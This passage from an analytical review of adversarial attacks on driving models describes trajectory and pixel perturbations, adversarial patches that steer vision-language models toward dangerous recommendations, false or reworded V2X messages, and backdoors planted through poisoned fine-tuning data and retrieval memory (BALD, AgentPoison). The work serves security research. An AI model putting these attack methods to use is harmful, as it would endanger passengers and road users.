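which is close to the limit of an ordinary car. Small measurement errors have the same effect, so the recorded data contain impossible accelerations of over 20 m/s², and limits based on those data are too loose. Cao and colleagues found that about 10% of the paths from Zhang's method broke the physical limits of a vehicle.

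AdvDO avoids this by choosing the controls instead of the positions. It first reconstructs a smooth path between the recorded points. It then adjusts the acceleration a and the curvature κ at each small time step Δt and calculates the motion from them:

new speed = speed + a × Δt

new heading = heading + speed × κ × Δt

Any path built this way is drivable as long as a and κ stay within a real car's limits. AdvDO raised the average error of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 m to 3.39 m. Zhang's method raised it to 2.34 m, but only to 1.88 m after Cao and colleagues corrected the method's physical limits. This suggests that much of the original method's effect depended on unrealistic motion. The comparison is a little unfair to Zhang, because Zhang's original attack used up to 100 rounds of optimisation and the comparison allowed only 30.

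Cao and colleagues also connected the predictor to two planners and let each planner choose a new path every half second. With one planner, the attacked car hit another vehicle in 12 of 150 scenes. With the other, it hit another vehicle in 7 scenes and left the road in 23. Some of the collisions may be artificial because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, so a vehicle behind the attacked car could not brake when it stopped.

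Two later papers that Yu and colleagues cite continued this work. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023) steered predictions towards a chosen target, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a stealthier attack that adapts to speed. These attacks remain hard to carry out because the attacker has to calculate a path in advance and then drive it very accurately beside a car whose speed may change. Lou and colleagues say they used cardboard for this reason.

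### Pixel and patch attacks on end-to-end planners

End-to-end planners go straight from sensor data to a path, so a false image can change the path without first causing a false object detection. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) attacks four of these planners with a method called DERAIL. None of the four is a language model. Each uses a neural network to score a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths against the camera images, then outputs the highest-scoring path without a separate check for collisions.

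This design helps the attacker because the set already contains many dangerous paths, and the attack succeeds as soon as one of them scores higher than the safe choice. DERAIL shifts the scores in favour of paths that drive forwards aggressively, drift sideways or change speed abruptly. An earlier method, DP-Attacker, simply increases the model's training error. With the same limit on pixel changes, DP-Attacker raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1% to 21%, and DERAIL raised it to 38%.

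The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's own fault. The pixel and patch tests used different sets of scenes, so each has its own clean (no-attack) rate.

| Planner | Clean | Pixel attack | Clean (patch test) | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
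| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The conclusion of *Off the Rails* gives a top collision rate of 60.4%, but in the detailed results that number is GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

The pixel attack changed only the front camera image, by at most 8 in each colour value. The attacker needs white-box knowledge and access to the camera feed, so the attack is best treated as a worst case. The attacker may not need to calculate a new pixel change, δ, for each frame. In a smaller test, adding one fixed δ to every frame gave DiffusionDrive a collision rate of 35%, compared with 44% when δ was calculated for each frame.

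Patches did much less damage, and even these results probably overstate their effect. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted the patches digitally onto vehicles in recorded images, scaling each patch to half the size of the vehicle's outline. They trained a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from that same drive. A real attacker would have to print a patch that works on scenes that were not used to train it.

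DERAIL also shows the problem with loose success criteria, because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. By this standard the pixel attack succeeded every time, but random patches also succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, even though they barely changed the collision rate.

### Adding a language model

A language model might seem to offer some protection, since it could use its broad knowledge of traffic to detect that something is wrong. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research models that take camera images and describe in words what the car should do.

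The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and two scenes. In one, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch filling the advertising panel of a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a car on a highway passes a billboard and has a concrete barrier on its right, and the patch is meant to make the model recommend turning right.

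This was a black-box attack. The search creates pairs of slightly different patches, runs the model with each, and moves towards the patch that produces a recommendation closer in meaning to the one the attacker wants. Fernandez and colleagues give a figure of about 6,000 queries per patch. They also evaluate each candidate under five random variations, which would bring the total to about 30,000. An attacker would need a copy of the model to run this search.

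The three models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The share of frames in which they mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92% to 21% for Dolphins, from 90% to 35% for OmniDrive and from 95% to 48% for LeapVAD.

LeapVAD's results suggest that the attack does more than make the model miss the pedestrian. In the crossing scene, the model's output recommended accelerating in 68% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48%. By these counts, at least 16% of frames had both. The true overlap could be smaller, because the count relied on keywords and accepted "crossing" as a mention of the pedestrian.

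The study measures only recommendations, not the resulting motion, and reports no collisions. It also has no random-patch control, so some of the effect could come from any strange picture beside the road, though a rise from about 5% to 75% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The reported duration of the attacks is hard to reconcile with the set-up. The billboard is visible from 80 m away, a distance a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough for about seven frames at the stated interval of half a second, but LeapVAD's average unbroken run of dangerous recommendations on the highway was 7.8 frames.

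Fernandez and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to how each one connects images to language. But the overall success rates are too close to rank the models, which also differ in many other ways. The evidence is stronger that all three failed often. A language model given a corrupted scene can explain it fluently, and in these tests the explanations often described a clear road.

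### Whether an attack on one model works on another

Most of these attackers had a copy of the model they were attacking. A carmaker can keep its model secret, so the risk to its cars depends largely on whether an attack developed on one model also works on another.

| Attack | Developed on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen path (Zhang and colleagues) | FQA or GRIP++ | Trajectron++ | About 16% of the error on the original model |
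| Chosen path (Zhang and colleagues) | GRIP++ or Trajectron++ | FQA | 61% to 65% of the error on the original model |
| Cardboard (Lou and colleagues) | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | Paths crossed in up to 31% of cases |
| Cardboard over several frames (Yu and colleagues) | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | Paths crossed in 26%, against 64% on the original |
| Pixel changes (Bouzidi and colleagues) | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | Collision rate rose from 6.3% to 10.1% |
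| Pixel changes (Bouzidi and colleagues) | DiffusionDrive or GTRS | The other family | Almost no effect |

Paths chosen by an attacker transfer between models better than pixel changes do. About 90% of Zhang's transferred paths raised the prediction error at least somewhat. A position has the same meaning in every predictor, but the effect of a pixel change depends on how each model resizes and encodes the image. DiffusionDrive uses images of 256 by 1,024 pixels and the GTRS planners use 512 by 2,048, and the two families have different image encoders. Some of the effect of pixel changes did carry over between GTRS planners, which share an encoder. The evidence for that is thin because the percentages fit a test of 79 scenes, in which a rise in the collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1% is three extra collisions.

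It is still unclear whether attacks transfer between models that contain a language model. Fernandez and colleagues describe querying Dolphins to optimise the patches, but elsewhere they describe the search as working on all three models. The high success rates on OmniDrive and LeapVAD would be strong evidence of transfer if they made every patch with Dolphins, but would not be evidence either way if they made a separate patch for each model.

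There is reason to expect some transfer, because Dolphins uses CLIP, a publicly available image encoder that other developers can also build on. An attacker who knew which encoder a car used could practise on it without access to the rest of the model. The GTRS results suggest this would help, though probably much less than having the whole model.

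## Changing one number in the scene description

Wang and Liu tested how much a single false number in the prompt can worsen a language model's forecast. They edited the text directly instead of attacking a sensor or a radio link, so their experiment covers only the last stage of an attack, in which a false number in the scene description leads to a wrong forecast.

They attacked their own rebuild of LC-LLM, the text-based lane-change predictor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B for 7,000 iterations on 100,000 highD samples, balanced between lane keeping, left changes and right changes, and tested it on 1,000 other samples. In each sample, the attacker could change one number about one surrounding vehicle by up to 10%. The speed, acceleration and track of the predicted vehicle stayed correct.

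Wang and Liu did not alter the predicted vehicle's data because a car measures its own motion with internal sensors, which are harder to reach. That reason applies only when the car is forecasting its own path, and Peng and colleagues designed LC-LLM to forecast the vehicles around the car. The predicted vehicle's speed and track then also come from cameras, radar or radio messages, so an attacker could falsify them too. The test therefore omits what may be the most useful data for an attacker to change.

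### How the search chooses a number

The attack uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a small group of candidate solutions by combining them. It needs only the model's outputs. Wang and Liu adapted it from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), in which changing a single pixel made image classifiers fail.

Each candidate has two parts: which number to change, and by what percentage. The search starts with five random candidates and repeats these steps for up to ten generations:

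1. Mutation: for each current candidate, the search picks three others at random (A, B and C) and combines them into a mutant, A + 0.5 × (B − C).
2. Crossover: the search builds a trial candidate. At least one of its two parts comes from the mutant. The other also comes from the mutant 90% of the time, and otherwise from the current candidate.
3. Selection: the model makes a forecast from the prompt with the trial change. If the prediction loss is higher than before, the trial replaces the current candidate.

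For example, the prompt printed in the paper's appendix describes two neighbouring cars with four numbers: left-front speed (1), left-front distance (2), left-rear speed (3) and left-rear distance (4). Suppose A raises number 3 by 4%, B raises number 4 by 6% and C lowers number 2 by 2%. The mutant then changes number 4, because 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 4. The change is 4% + 0.5 × (6% − (−2%)) = 8%, which raises the left-rear distance from 60 m to about 65 m.

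This arithmetic suits the percentages better than the labels, because a 7% change lies between 6% and 8%, while the order of the four labels is arbitrary. Pixel coordinates are meaningful because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but moving the search from one number in the prompt to another is mostly guesswork.

The search is also small, at 55 queries per scene (five starting candidates plus ten generations of five). Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries per image. The example prompt gives speeds to two decimal places and distances in whole metres, so it allows only about 3,600 changes within the 10% limit. Trying them all would take about 50 minutes at the speed Peng and colleagues reported for LC-LLM. Doing this for even a few dozen scenes would show the true worst case, which could be worse than the published results.

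### What one false number did

The table gives the position errors four seconds ahead, as root mean square errors, and the average F1 score for the manoeuvre.

| | No change | Random change | Optimised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways error | 0.62 m | 0.65 m | 0.93 m |
| Forward error | 0.78 m | 0.66 m | 0.86 m |
| Mean of the two | 0.70 m | 0.66 m | 0.90 m |
| F1 score | 92 | 91 | 81 |

The mean error rose by 29%. Wang and Liu give 19% at one point in their text, but their introduction and results table have 29%, which matches the arithmetic. The 12% fall they report in F1 is relative, and the absolute fall is 11 points.

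The optimised changes did nearly all of their harm sideways, where they raised the error by half, or 31 cm. They raised the forward error by only 8 cm. Random changes lowered the forward error by 12 cm, and since there is no good reason for random errors to improve a forecast, 12 cm is a rough guide to how far this figure can move by chance. The forward effect may therefore not be real. The sideways effect is much more convincing, because random changes moved that error by just 3 cm.

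Judging by the manoeuvre scores, the attack seems to have left most forecasts roughly as they were and made some very wrong, which would explain why the average rise was only 31 cm. Without an attack, the model recognised every vehicle that kept its lane. Under attack, it recognised 76% and forecast a lane change for the rest, mostly to the left. It also missed 25% of real left changes, up from 11%, but recognised right changes almost as well as before.

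The scores are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of the three manoeuvres. If the test set was split that way, the attack made the model predict the wrong manoeuvre in about an additional 13% of scenes. An extra sideways error of roughly 1.9 m in each of those scenes would account for the whole rise in the average, and that distance is enough to put a car across a lane line.

The search most often selected the speeds of the vehicles ahead, at the left front and at the right front, and the distances to the vehicle behind and the one at the left front. A human driver would check most of these before changing lanes. The model seems to have used relevant information, which the attack made false.

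Peng and colleagues also tested LC-LLM with only the predicted vehicle's own data, leaving out the map, the neighbours and the written reasoning. By their figures, this raised the sideways error by about 12%. The one-number attack raised it by 50%. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different models, but it suggests that one well-chosen false number about a neighbour can be worse than having no information about neighbours.

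The rebuilt model was also less accurate than the original, LC-LLM, even before the attack. Its sideways error after four seconds was 0.62 m, compared with 0.21 m for LC-LLM. Nobody has tested whether the original fails as easily.

### When 10% is a large change

Wang and Liu describe their changes as minor and physically plausible. Whether a 10% change is minor depends on which number it applies to, as the printed prompt shows. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the paper.

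Take the car at the left rear again, travelling at 91.84 km/h behind a predicted car at 78.52 km/h.

| Change to the left-rear car | Gap | Closing speed | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m | 13.32 km/h | 16 s |
| Speed raised by 10% | 60 m | 22.50 km/h | 10 s |
| Speed lowered by 10% | 60 m | 4.14 km/h | 52 s |
| Distance raised by 10% | 66 m | 13.32 km/h | 18 s |
| Distance lowered by 10% | 54 m | 13.32 km/h | 15 s |

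Changing the distance makes little difference. Changing the speed makes a large one, because the closing speed is the difference between two similar numbers:

relative change in closing speed = 10% × 91.84 / (91.84 − 78.52) ≈ 69%

A driver thinking of moving left would care about the difference between 10 and 52 seconds. But even in the 10-second case, the car behind would be 35 m away when the four-second forecast ends, so the driver could still change lanes.

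The effect is sharper for the car at the left front. It is travelling at 85.43 km/h, faster than the predicted car, so the rules that Peng and colleagues used for the written reasoning label the left front "free". Lowering its speed by 10%, to 76.89 km/h, changes the label to "blocked". The two cars are 103 m apart, so the change makes almost no practical difference over the next four seconds.

These examples raise a problem for the whole experiment, because a good predictor should sometimes give a different answer when the altered prompt describes a different situation. When Peng and colleagues wrote 240 unusual scenes in which a neighbouring vehicle brakes hard or speeds up, they counted it as a strength that LC-LLM adjusted its forecast. Wang and Liu score every forecast against what the vehicle really did, so a reasonable response to false information counts as an error, just as an overreaction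 to a trivial change does.

Both faults matter for safety. More training might fix an overreaction, but no predictor can give the right answer if it has to rely on a false number. Showing the altered scenes to experienced drivers could distinguish the two faults, as could checking whether the forecast changes when the closing time barely does, but Wang and Liu did neither.

The changes are also much larger than ordinary sensor noise. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) models the typical error of a car's own sensors as 0.1% of the distance to the object. At 60 m this is 6 cm, while the attacker may add 6 m. The typical speed error in the same model is about 0.2 km/h, and the attacker may change the speed by 9 km/h. Radio messages can contain larger position errors, because a car that reports another vehicle's position also passes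 on the error in its own. Salehi and colleagues use a typical size of up to 2 m for this error, and 5 m in an extreme test. A false distance might therefore pass as a bad radio report, but a speed error of 9 km/h would need deliberate tampering or a serious fault.

### Bigger changes and other models

Larger limits did more damage. With changes of up to 20%, F1 fell to 74 and the mean position error rose to 0.94 m. With changes of up to 30%, F1 fell to 72 and the error rose to 1.13 m. At the 30% limit, the model forecast a lane change for 62% of the vehicles that kept their lane. It also correctly forecast more of the real lane changes than under the 10% attack, presumably because it was forecasting lane changes so often.

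Wang and Liu also tried the 10% attack on the smaller Llama-2-7B, on the 13B model with fine-tuning stopped after 4,500 iterations, and on a 13B model they trained to write chain-of-thought before its answer. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the result without the attack, then with it.

| Model | Mean position error | F1 | Lane keeping recognised | Left changes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
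| 13B, 7,000 iterations | 0.70 → 0.90 m | 92 → 81 | 100 → 76% | 89 → 75% |
| 13B, 4,500 iterations | 0.71 → 0.75 m | 90 → 84 | 100 → 94% | 83 → 70% |
| 7B | 0.88 → 0.89 m | 87 → 80 | 100 → 90% | 73 → 67% |
| 13B with reasoning | 0.69 → 0.77 m | 95 → 88 | 100 → 100% | 91 → 70% |

Wang and Liu suggest from these results that larger and more specialised models are more accurate but easier to mislead. The 7B model is poor evidence for this. Its scores fell less because they started lower, and under attack it was no better than the 13B model, so a carmaker would not gain robustness by choosing it.

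The 7B result is also odd. The model's F1 fell by seven points, yet its position error hardly changed, and its sideways error after four seconds fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91 m, even though the attack searches for the largest error. Wang and Liu do not explain this. Perhaps the search loss measures something other than position error, or the model predicted the wrong manoeuvre but still a sensible path.

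Stopping the training early has better support. In normal conditions, it lowered the F1 score by two points and made predictions 1 cm less accurate, but under attack it reduced the mean error from 0.90 m to 0.75 m. Wang and Liu think longer training made the model rely too heavily on exact values. This is plausible, but two stopping points are not enough to show a trend.

The model with written reasoning had the best F1 both with and without the attack, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wang and Liu suggest that reasoning spreads the model's attention over several features, so one false value matters less. Their analysis of individual features somewhat supports this, because the harm no longer came from just a few numbers. Written reasoning takes extra computation in training and in use.

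But the gain from reasoning came from fewer false alarms, and a missed lane change is usually the more dangerous error. The model no longer forecast lane changes for vehicles that kept their lane, yet under attack it missed 30% of real left changes, compared with 25% for the model without reasoning. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The other two variants also raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they missed fewer real lane changes.

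The switch from "free" to "blocked" is one possible cause. A model that has learned to list a slow car at the left front as an obstacle might then predict that no vehicle will move left. No published experiment has tested this directly.

Each row of the table also appears to come from a single training run. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) trained several conventional predictors five times each and found that the influence of particular neighbours varied a lot between runs of the same model. If language-model predictors vary in the same way, a second 13B model trained with identical settings could have different weak points. The differences between rows may then be due as much to chance in training as to model size or reasoning.

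### An attacker who knows the future

Wang and Liu measure the damage against the vehicle's true future path, which a live attacker does not have.

One of the two authors had already addressed this problem in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which states that an attacker on a forecasting model cannot use future values. The attack in that paper replaces the true future with the model's own forecast from clean data, and then with a sequence of random noise towards which it steers the output. If a vehicle attack used the model's own forecast in this way, it would probably do somewhat less damage, because moving a forecast that was already wrong can bring it closer to the truth.

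Time is another obstacle, because at LC-LLM's reported speed, 55 queries take about 46 seconds, while the forecast under attack covers only four seconds. Wang and Liu acknowledge that the search requires a lot of computation and suggest that changes might transfer between models, or that a table prepared in advance could replace the search. They propose the table as a quicker way to look for weaknesses, but it would also make the threat more realistic. Nobody has measured how much damage an attacker could still do with one attempt, a prepared rule and no knowledge of the future.

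The single random changes did no overall harm, perhaps because many of them concerned a vehicle that hardly mattered in the scene. Jost and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the conventional predictors they studied, in which a few neighbours improved the forecast and many made it worse, so the effects nearly cancelled out. If a model benefits little overall from its neighbours, a random error about one of them may help as often as it hurts.

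### Would a conventional predictor do any better?

Wang and Liu list the lack of a conventional predictor for comparison among their study's limitations. Peng and colleagues had compared LC-LLM with two conventional networks, but only on clean data. Wang and Liu's experiment therefore shows that one language-model predictor is fragile, but not that language models are more fragile than conventional predictors.

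The closest direct comparison comes from forecasting things such as traffic volume, electricity data and exchange rates. Liu and colleagues altered the input data by 2% of its average value. For hourly traffic in Istanbul, this attack raised the error of a GPT-4-based forecaster by 56%, while random noise of the same size raised it by 11%. The attack raised the error of two conventional networks, iTransformer and TimesNet, by 4% and 2% respectively.

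Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less resilient than conventional networks. They base this comparison on GPT-4 and TimeGPT, and the result is less clear for Llama 2, the model family behind LC-LLM. Across five datasets, the attack raised the Llama 2 forecaster's error by 3% to 28%. This was about as much as for one conventional network, iTransformer (4% to 23%), and more than for the other, TimesNet (2% to 7%).

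Conventional vehicle predictors also have serious weaknesses. Salehi and colleagues tested five recent ones, all trained on clean recordings, on noisy data. Position noise typical of radio reports raised their errors by up to six times. The researchers call the models relatively robust to ordinary sensor noise, which seems generous because sensor noise alone raised the average error of the best path from 0.61 to 0.86 m for DeMo++, the most robust of the five. When they retrained two of the models on noisy data, errors rose by less than 1.5 times even in the extreme test, so much of the fragility came from training on unrealistically clean data. Wang and Liu also trained on clean data.

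These results do not show that the language model is more robust, because Salehi and colleagues added noise to every object at every moment, including the predicted vehicle's past track, while Wang and Liu changed one number about one neighbour. A fair test would give both kinds of predictor the same false speed in the same highway scenes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or repeated the original experiment.

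Attacks on conventional predictors have also kept developing. *DTP-Attack* (2026) needs only a yes or no after each query on whether the forecast is wrong by the attacker's standard, which is even less feedback than the one-number search uses.

### Is this a semantic attack?

A false speed is a semantic attack if it arrives in a radio message and a sensor attack if it comes from a tampered radar. Wang and Liu carried out neither kind of attack, but their results apply equally to both.

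The experiment also differs from most attacks on text because it changes a fact and leaves the wording alone. Teymoorianfard and colleagues, for example, reword a command without changing its meaning. The same false speed would make a conventional predictor's input equally wrong, and Zhang and colleagues had already misled conventional predictors with small changes to past positions. This experiment does not reveal the different kind of weakness that Yang and colleagues argue language models have.

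The way language models handle digits might be a weakness specific to them. Raising a speed from 99.98 to 100.02 km/h changes every digit but has no practical effect on the traffic, while raising it from 81.00 to 89.00 km/h changes one digit and matters a great deal. If the forecast jumped in the first case, the text format would be the cause. Wang and Liu do not separate their changes into these two kinds.

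The prompt makes the attack easier because it gives LC-LLM only one speed and one distance for each neighbouring vehicle, with no history, so a false speed can't be checked against anything else in the text. The conventional predictors that Salehi and colleagues tested receive five seconds of positions, speeds and headings for each object, at ten per second. If an attacker falsified one speed there, it would be inconsistent with the other 49 speeds and the object's recorded positions. A text prompt could include the same history, but it would require many more tokens and slow the forecast.

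## False messages, stored examples and training data

Wang and Liu edited the prompt directly, but a real attacker needs a way to get false information to the model. Other people supply much of what a driving model reads. It may receive live messages from other vehicles, look up stored examples of earlier situations, and rely on patterns learned from training data that strangers collected. A false message works only while somebody sends it, but a planted example or training sample can stay unused for months until the right scene comes up.

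### Cooperative driving in natural language

Standard V2X messages consist mainly of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) lists places where ordinary language already appears alongside them, including text fields in hazard notifications, advisories from roadside units and navigation updates. The paper places the language models that process this text outside safety-critical control. Driving based on natural-language messages between cars is still a research idea.

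The idea is attractive because the alternatives have drawbacks. Raw camera and LiDAR data use too much bandwidth, a neural network's internal features are useful only to a compatible network, and a list of detected objects leaves out what drivers intend to do. A short sentence can convey that a pedestrian is about to cross but may hesitate.

In *SafeCoop*, Gao and colleagues attack a system in which each car's language model describes the scene, the objects in it, the car's destination and its next move. The car adds its position, speed and heading as numbers and broadcasts the result. The receiving car must convert the directions, because the sender's left may be the receiver's right. A language model first turns each phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence. A geometric calculation then shifts these to the receiver's viewpoint, and a language model writes them as a sentence.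 This process adds errors even to truthful messages. In one example, "nearby" becomes 4 m with a confidence of 0.3. The driving model reads the converted messages together with its own camera view and chooses an action.

A single message can make a large difference. SimLingo is a model that takes a camera image and text and outputs the car's future path. In *LANTERN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it to respond to hazard warnings, then ran it through 120 simulated hazards with a warning, without one, and with the warning changed in several ways.

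| Warning | Runs with a collision | Runs blocked or timed out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 19.2% |
| Correct and on time | 0% | 5.8% |
| Late | 14.9% | 7.6% |
| Continued for 10 s too long | 0% | 29.7% |
| Hazard's position wrong by about 2 m | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Same meaning in new words | 25.7% | 5.9% |

None of these changes was an attack, but an attacker who could delay, replay or edit messages would cause similar ones. The rewording result is the most troubling because it suggests that an attacker might do harm by rephrasing a true warning. Training used one fixed sentence pattern for each type of hazard, and the model evidently learned the patterns better than their meaning.

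The simulated routes did not include false warnings, but another experiment in the study comes close to testing them. Liu and colleagues gave the model a warning for each of 600 recorded frames from nuScenes. They chose frames in which the hazard could plausibly arise rather than frames in which it did. The warning clearly changed the predicted path in 94.8% of the frames. Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the training carries over to real images. The result also suggests that the model will act on a warning that the camera images barely support.

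### Four attacks on the messages

Gao and colleagues tested 32 critical scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with four connected vehicles in each and GPT-4.1-mini as the driving model. They used four classes of attack:

- **Lost messages:** the attacker jams or floods the radio channel. The simulation randomly drops parts of messages, or everything sent between two cars.
- **Delayed or replayed messages:** the attacker delivers an old message in place of the current one, or alongside it. The content was true when the sender wrote it.
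- **False content:** a language model rewrites the message. It may invent an emergency, move or remove objects, or insert unsafe advice into the sender's stated intentions. The attacker can also add small random errors to the numbers.
- **Forged identities:** the attacker invents extra vehicles that appear to confirm a false report.

The table gives the results without any defence, with collisions per kilometre.

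| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Hit a vehicle | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94% | 72.07% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| No cooperation | 34.72% | 55.71% | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Lost messages | 39.60% | 58.02% | 1.49 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Delayed or replayed | 42.30% | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| False content | 30.31% | 42.63% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
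| False content and forged identities | 35.13% | 49.32% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

False messages produced the lowest driving score, 4.4 points below that of cars that received no messages. This gap is weak evidence that false messages are worse than none, because the score rose by 5.3 points in the control experiment with meaningless characters. The drop of almost 26 points compared with honest messages is much more convincing.

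Most of that loss came from unfinished routes. Dividing the average score by the average share of the route completed gives a rough penalty factor for infractions, which is 0.78 with honest messages and 0.71 with false content. The factor fell by about 8%, while the distance completed fell by 41%. The published results do not show why the cars failed to finish, but they may have stopped in response to invented emergencies. On a real road, stopping can be unsafe if the driver behind does not expect it.

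Lost messages had the opposite effect. They left the driving score above that of cars without cooperation, but nearly tripled the rate of collisions with other vehicles, from 0.51 to 1.49 per kilometre. Cars that received no messages at all had a rate of 1.04. Perhaps a model that gets some messages treats a missing one as a sign that the road is clear. The difference could also be chance, because there were only 32 scenarios and Gao and colleagues give no margins of error. Which attack looks worst depends on whether you compare driving scores or collision rates. It is also much easier to build a jammer than to write a convincing false message.

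Forged identities did not make false content more harmful. The driving score rose from 30.31% with no forged vehicles to 35.13% with three, 37.78% with ten and 35.51% with twenty. Gao and colleagues again suspect that the longer input affected the score. A simpler explanation may be that extra identities are most useful against a receiver that checks how many senders agree, and these undefended cars had no such check.

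The false-content class also covers several kinds of message. Some invent an obstacle, which is a false statement about the road. Others advise ignoring a safety rule, which is an instruction, and some add irrelevant remarks about a driver's age, sex or race. A model could be vulnerable to false statements but not to instructions, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues report a single score for the whole class, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from false facts.

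### From a false message to a false forecast

*SafeCoop* measures how the cars drove, not how well they predicted other vehicles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) is a V2X study that does measure prediction, but it uses no language. It attacks cars that share the internal features of their perception networks and then track and predict vehicles with conventional software.

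The attacker in this study is a participating car with a valid identity. It alters its own shared data so that a real vehicle near the victim appears up to 0.5 m out of place in each frame. As with the cardboard attack on LiDAR, the tracker registers these small shifts as movement, and the predictor extends it into a lane change. The predicted path moved by up to 10 m on average, and in 25% to 50% of cases the vehicle appeared to enter the victim's danger zone. In closed-loop simulation, the attack caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. The reverse attack, which made an approaching vehicle seem to stay away, raised the risk of a collision in 40% of scenarios.

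Zhang and colleagues had to design a small neural network that could produce the false features in under 50 milliseconds. They call the attack trivial when cars share finished lists of object positions, because the attacker can just write the wrong position. Messages in ordinary language are equally easy to falsify.

Some newer research is moving away from messages written in sentences. In *LACO* (2026), which is built on the same simulation platform as *SafeCoop*, cars exchange a compressed form of the language model's internal state. Falsifying such a message would presumably take more skill than rewriting a sentence, but a person couldn't read the message to see what was wrong.

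### Backdoors in driving decisions

An attacker who sends false messages has to act while the victim is driving, but one who plants a backdoor does most of the work beforehand. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024) presents BALD, a set of backdoor attacks tested on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Those models are now old, but BALD remains the fullest test of backdoors in language models that make driving decisions.

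BALD assumes that the attacker fine-tunes a model for driving and publishes it on a public platform. Among the ordinary training examples are some that pair a trigger with a dangerous decision. A developer who downloads the model finds that it drives well and puts it to use. BALD has three kinds of trigger:

- **Words:** an unusual phrase in the prompt sets off the dangerous decision.
- **A scene:** a particular arrangement of ordinary objects acts as the trigger.
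- **Retrieved knowledge:** the attacker adds an entry to the database in which the model looks up similar situations. The entry is factually correct but contains the trigger words. When the car meets a matching scene, the software retrieves the entry and the words reach the model.

The table shows how often each trigger produced the attacker's decision. HighwayEnv is a simple highway simulator. A false alarm is a dangerous decision in a scene that resembles the trigger scene but differs in some detail.

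| Model and test data | Words | Scene | False alarms (scene) | Retrieved knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 100% | 95.1% | 13.1% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 100% | 78.0% | 12.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2, HighwayEnv | 100% | 74.2% | 22.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama 2, nuScenes | 100% | 86.0% | 16.0% | 35.5% |
| PaLM 2, HighwayEnv | 100% | 100% | 42.0% | 95.2% |
| PaLM 2, nuScenes | 100% | 36.0% | 2.0% | 35.5% |

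Trigger words worked every time, and poisoning 7.5% of the fine-tuning data was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. The backdoored models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary scenes, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. GPT-3.5 with a word backdoor made the right decision in 74% of clean nuScenes cases, compared with 72% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

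Scene triggers were less reliable. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 65% and up to 90%, but the detailed results range from 36% to 100%. The PaLM 2 results show how hard it is to make a backdoor fire only in the intended scenes. On HighwayEnv it always worked but also fired in 42% of similar scenes, and on nuScenes it rarely fired by mistake but usually failed. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the researchers cut mistaken firings from 96% to 12% by adding similar scenes with correct decisions and making the reasoning for the two kinds of scene more distinct, but the success rate also fell from 94% to 78%. Scene backdoors can also have visible effects on ordinary driving, as GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean HighwayEnv scenes fell from 100% to 78%.

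In the nuScenes test, the attack on retrieved knowledge failed only when the retriever did not find the planted entry. The success rate was 35.5% for all three models because the retriever is a separate program that works the same way for each. The HighwayEnv entry described a rare and very specific scene, which the retriever matched reliably, while the nuScenes entry described something more common. An attacker must therefore choose between a reliable trigger that cars seldom encounter and a common one that often fails, unless the attacker also stages the scene.

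### Planted memories without a backdoored model

BALD's retrieval attack needs a model that the attacker has already trained. *AgentPoison*, from the same year, does not retrain the model and changes only its memory. The attacker added 20 experiences to the roughly 23,000 stored by Agent-Driver, a driving agent.

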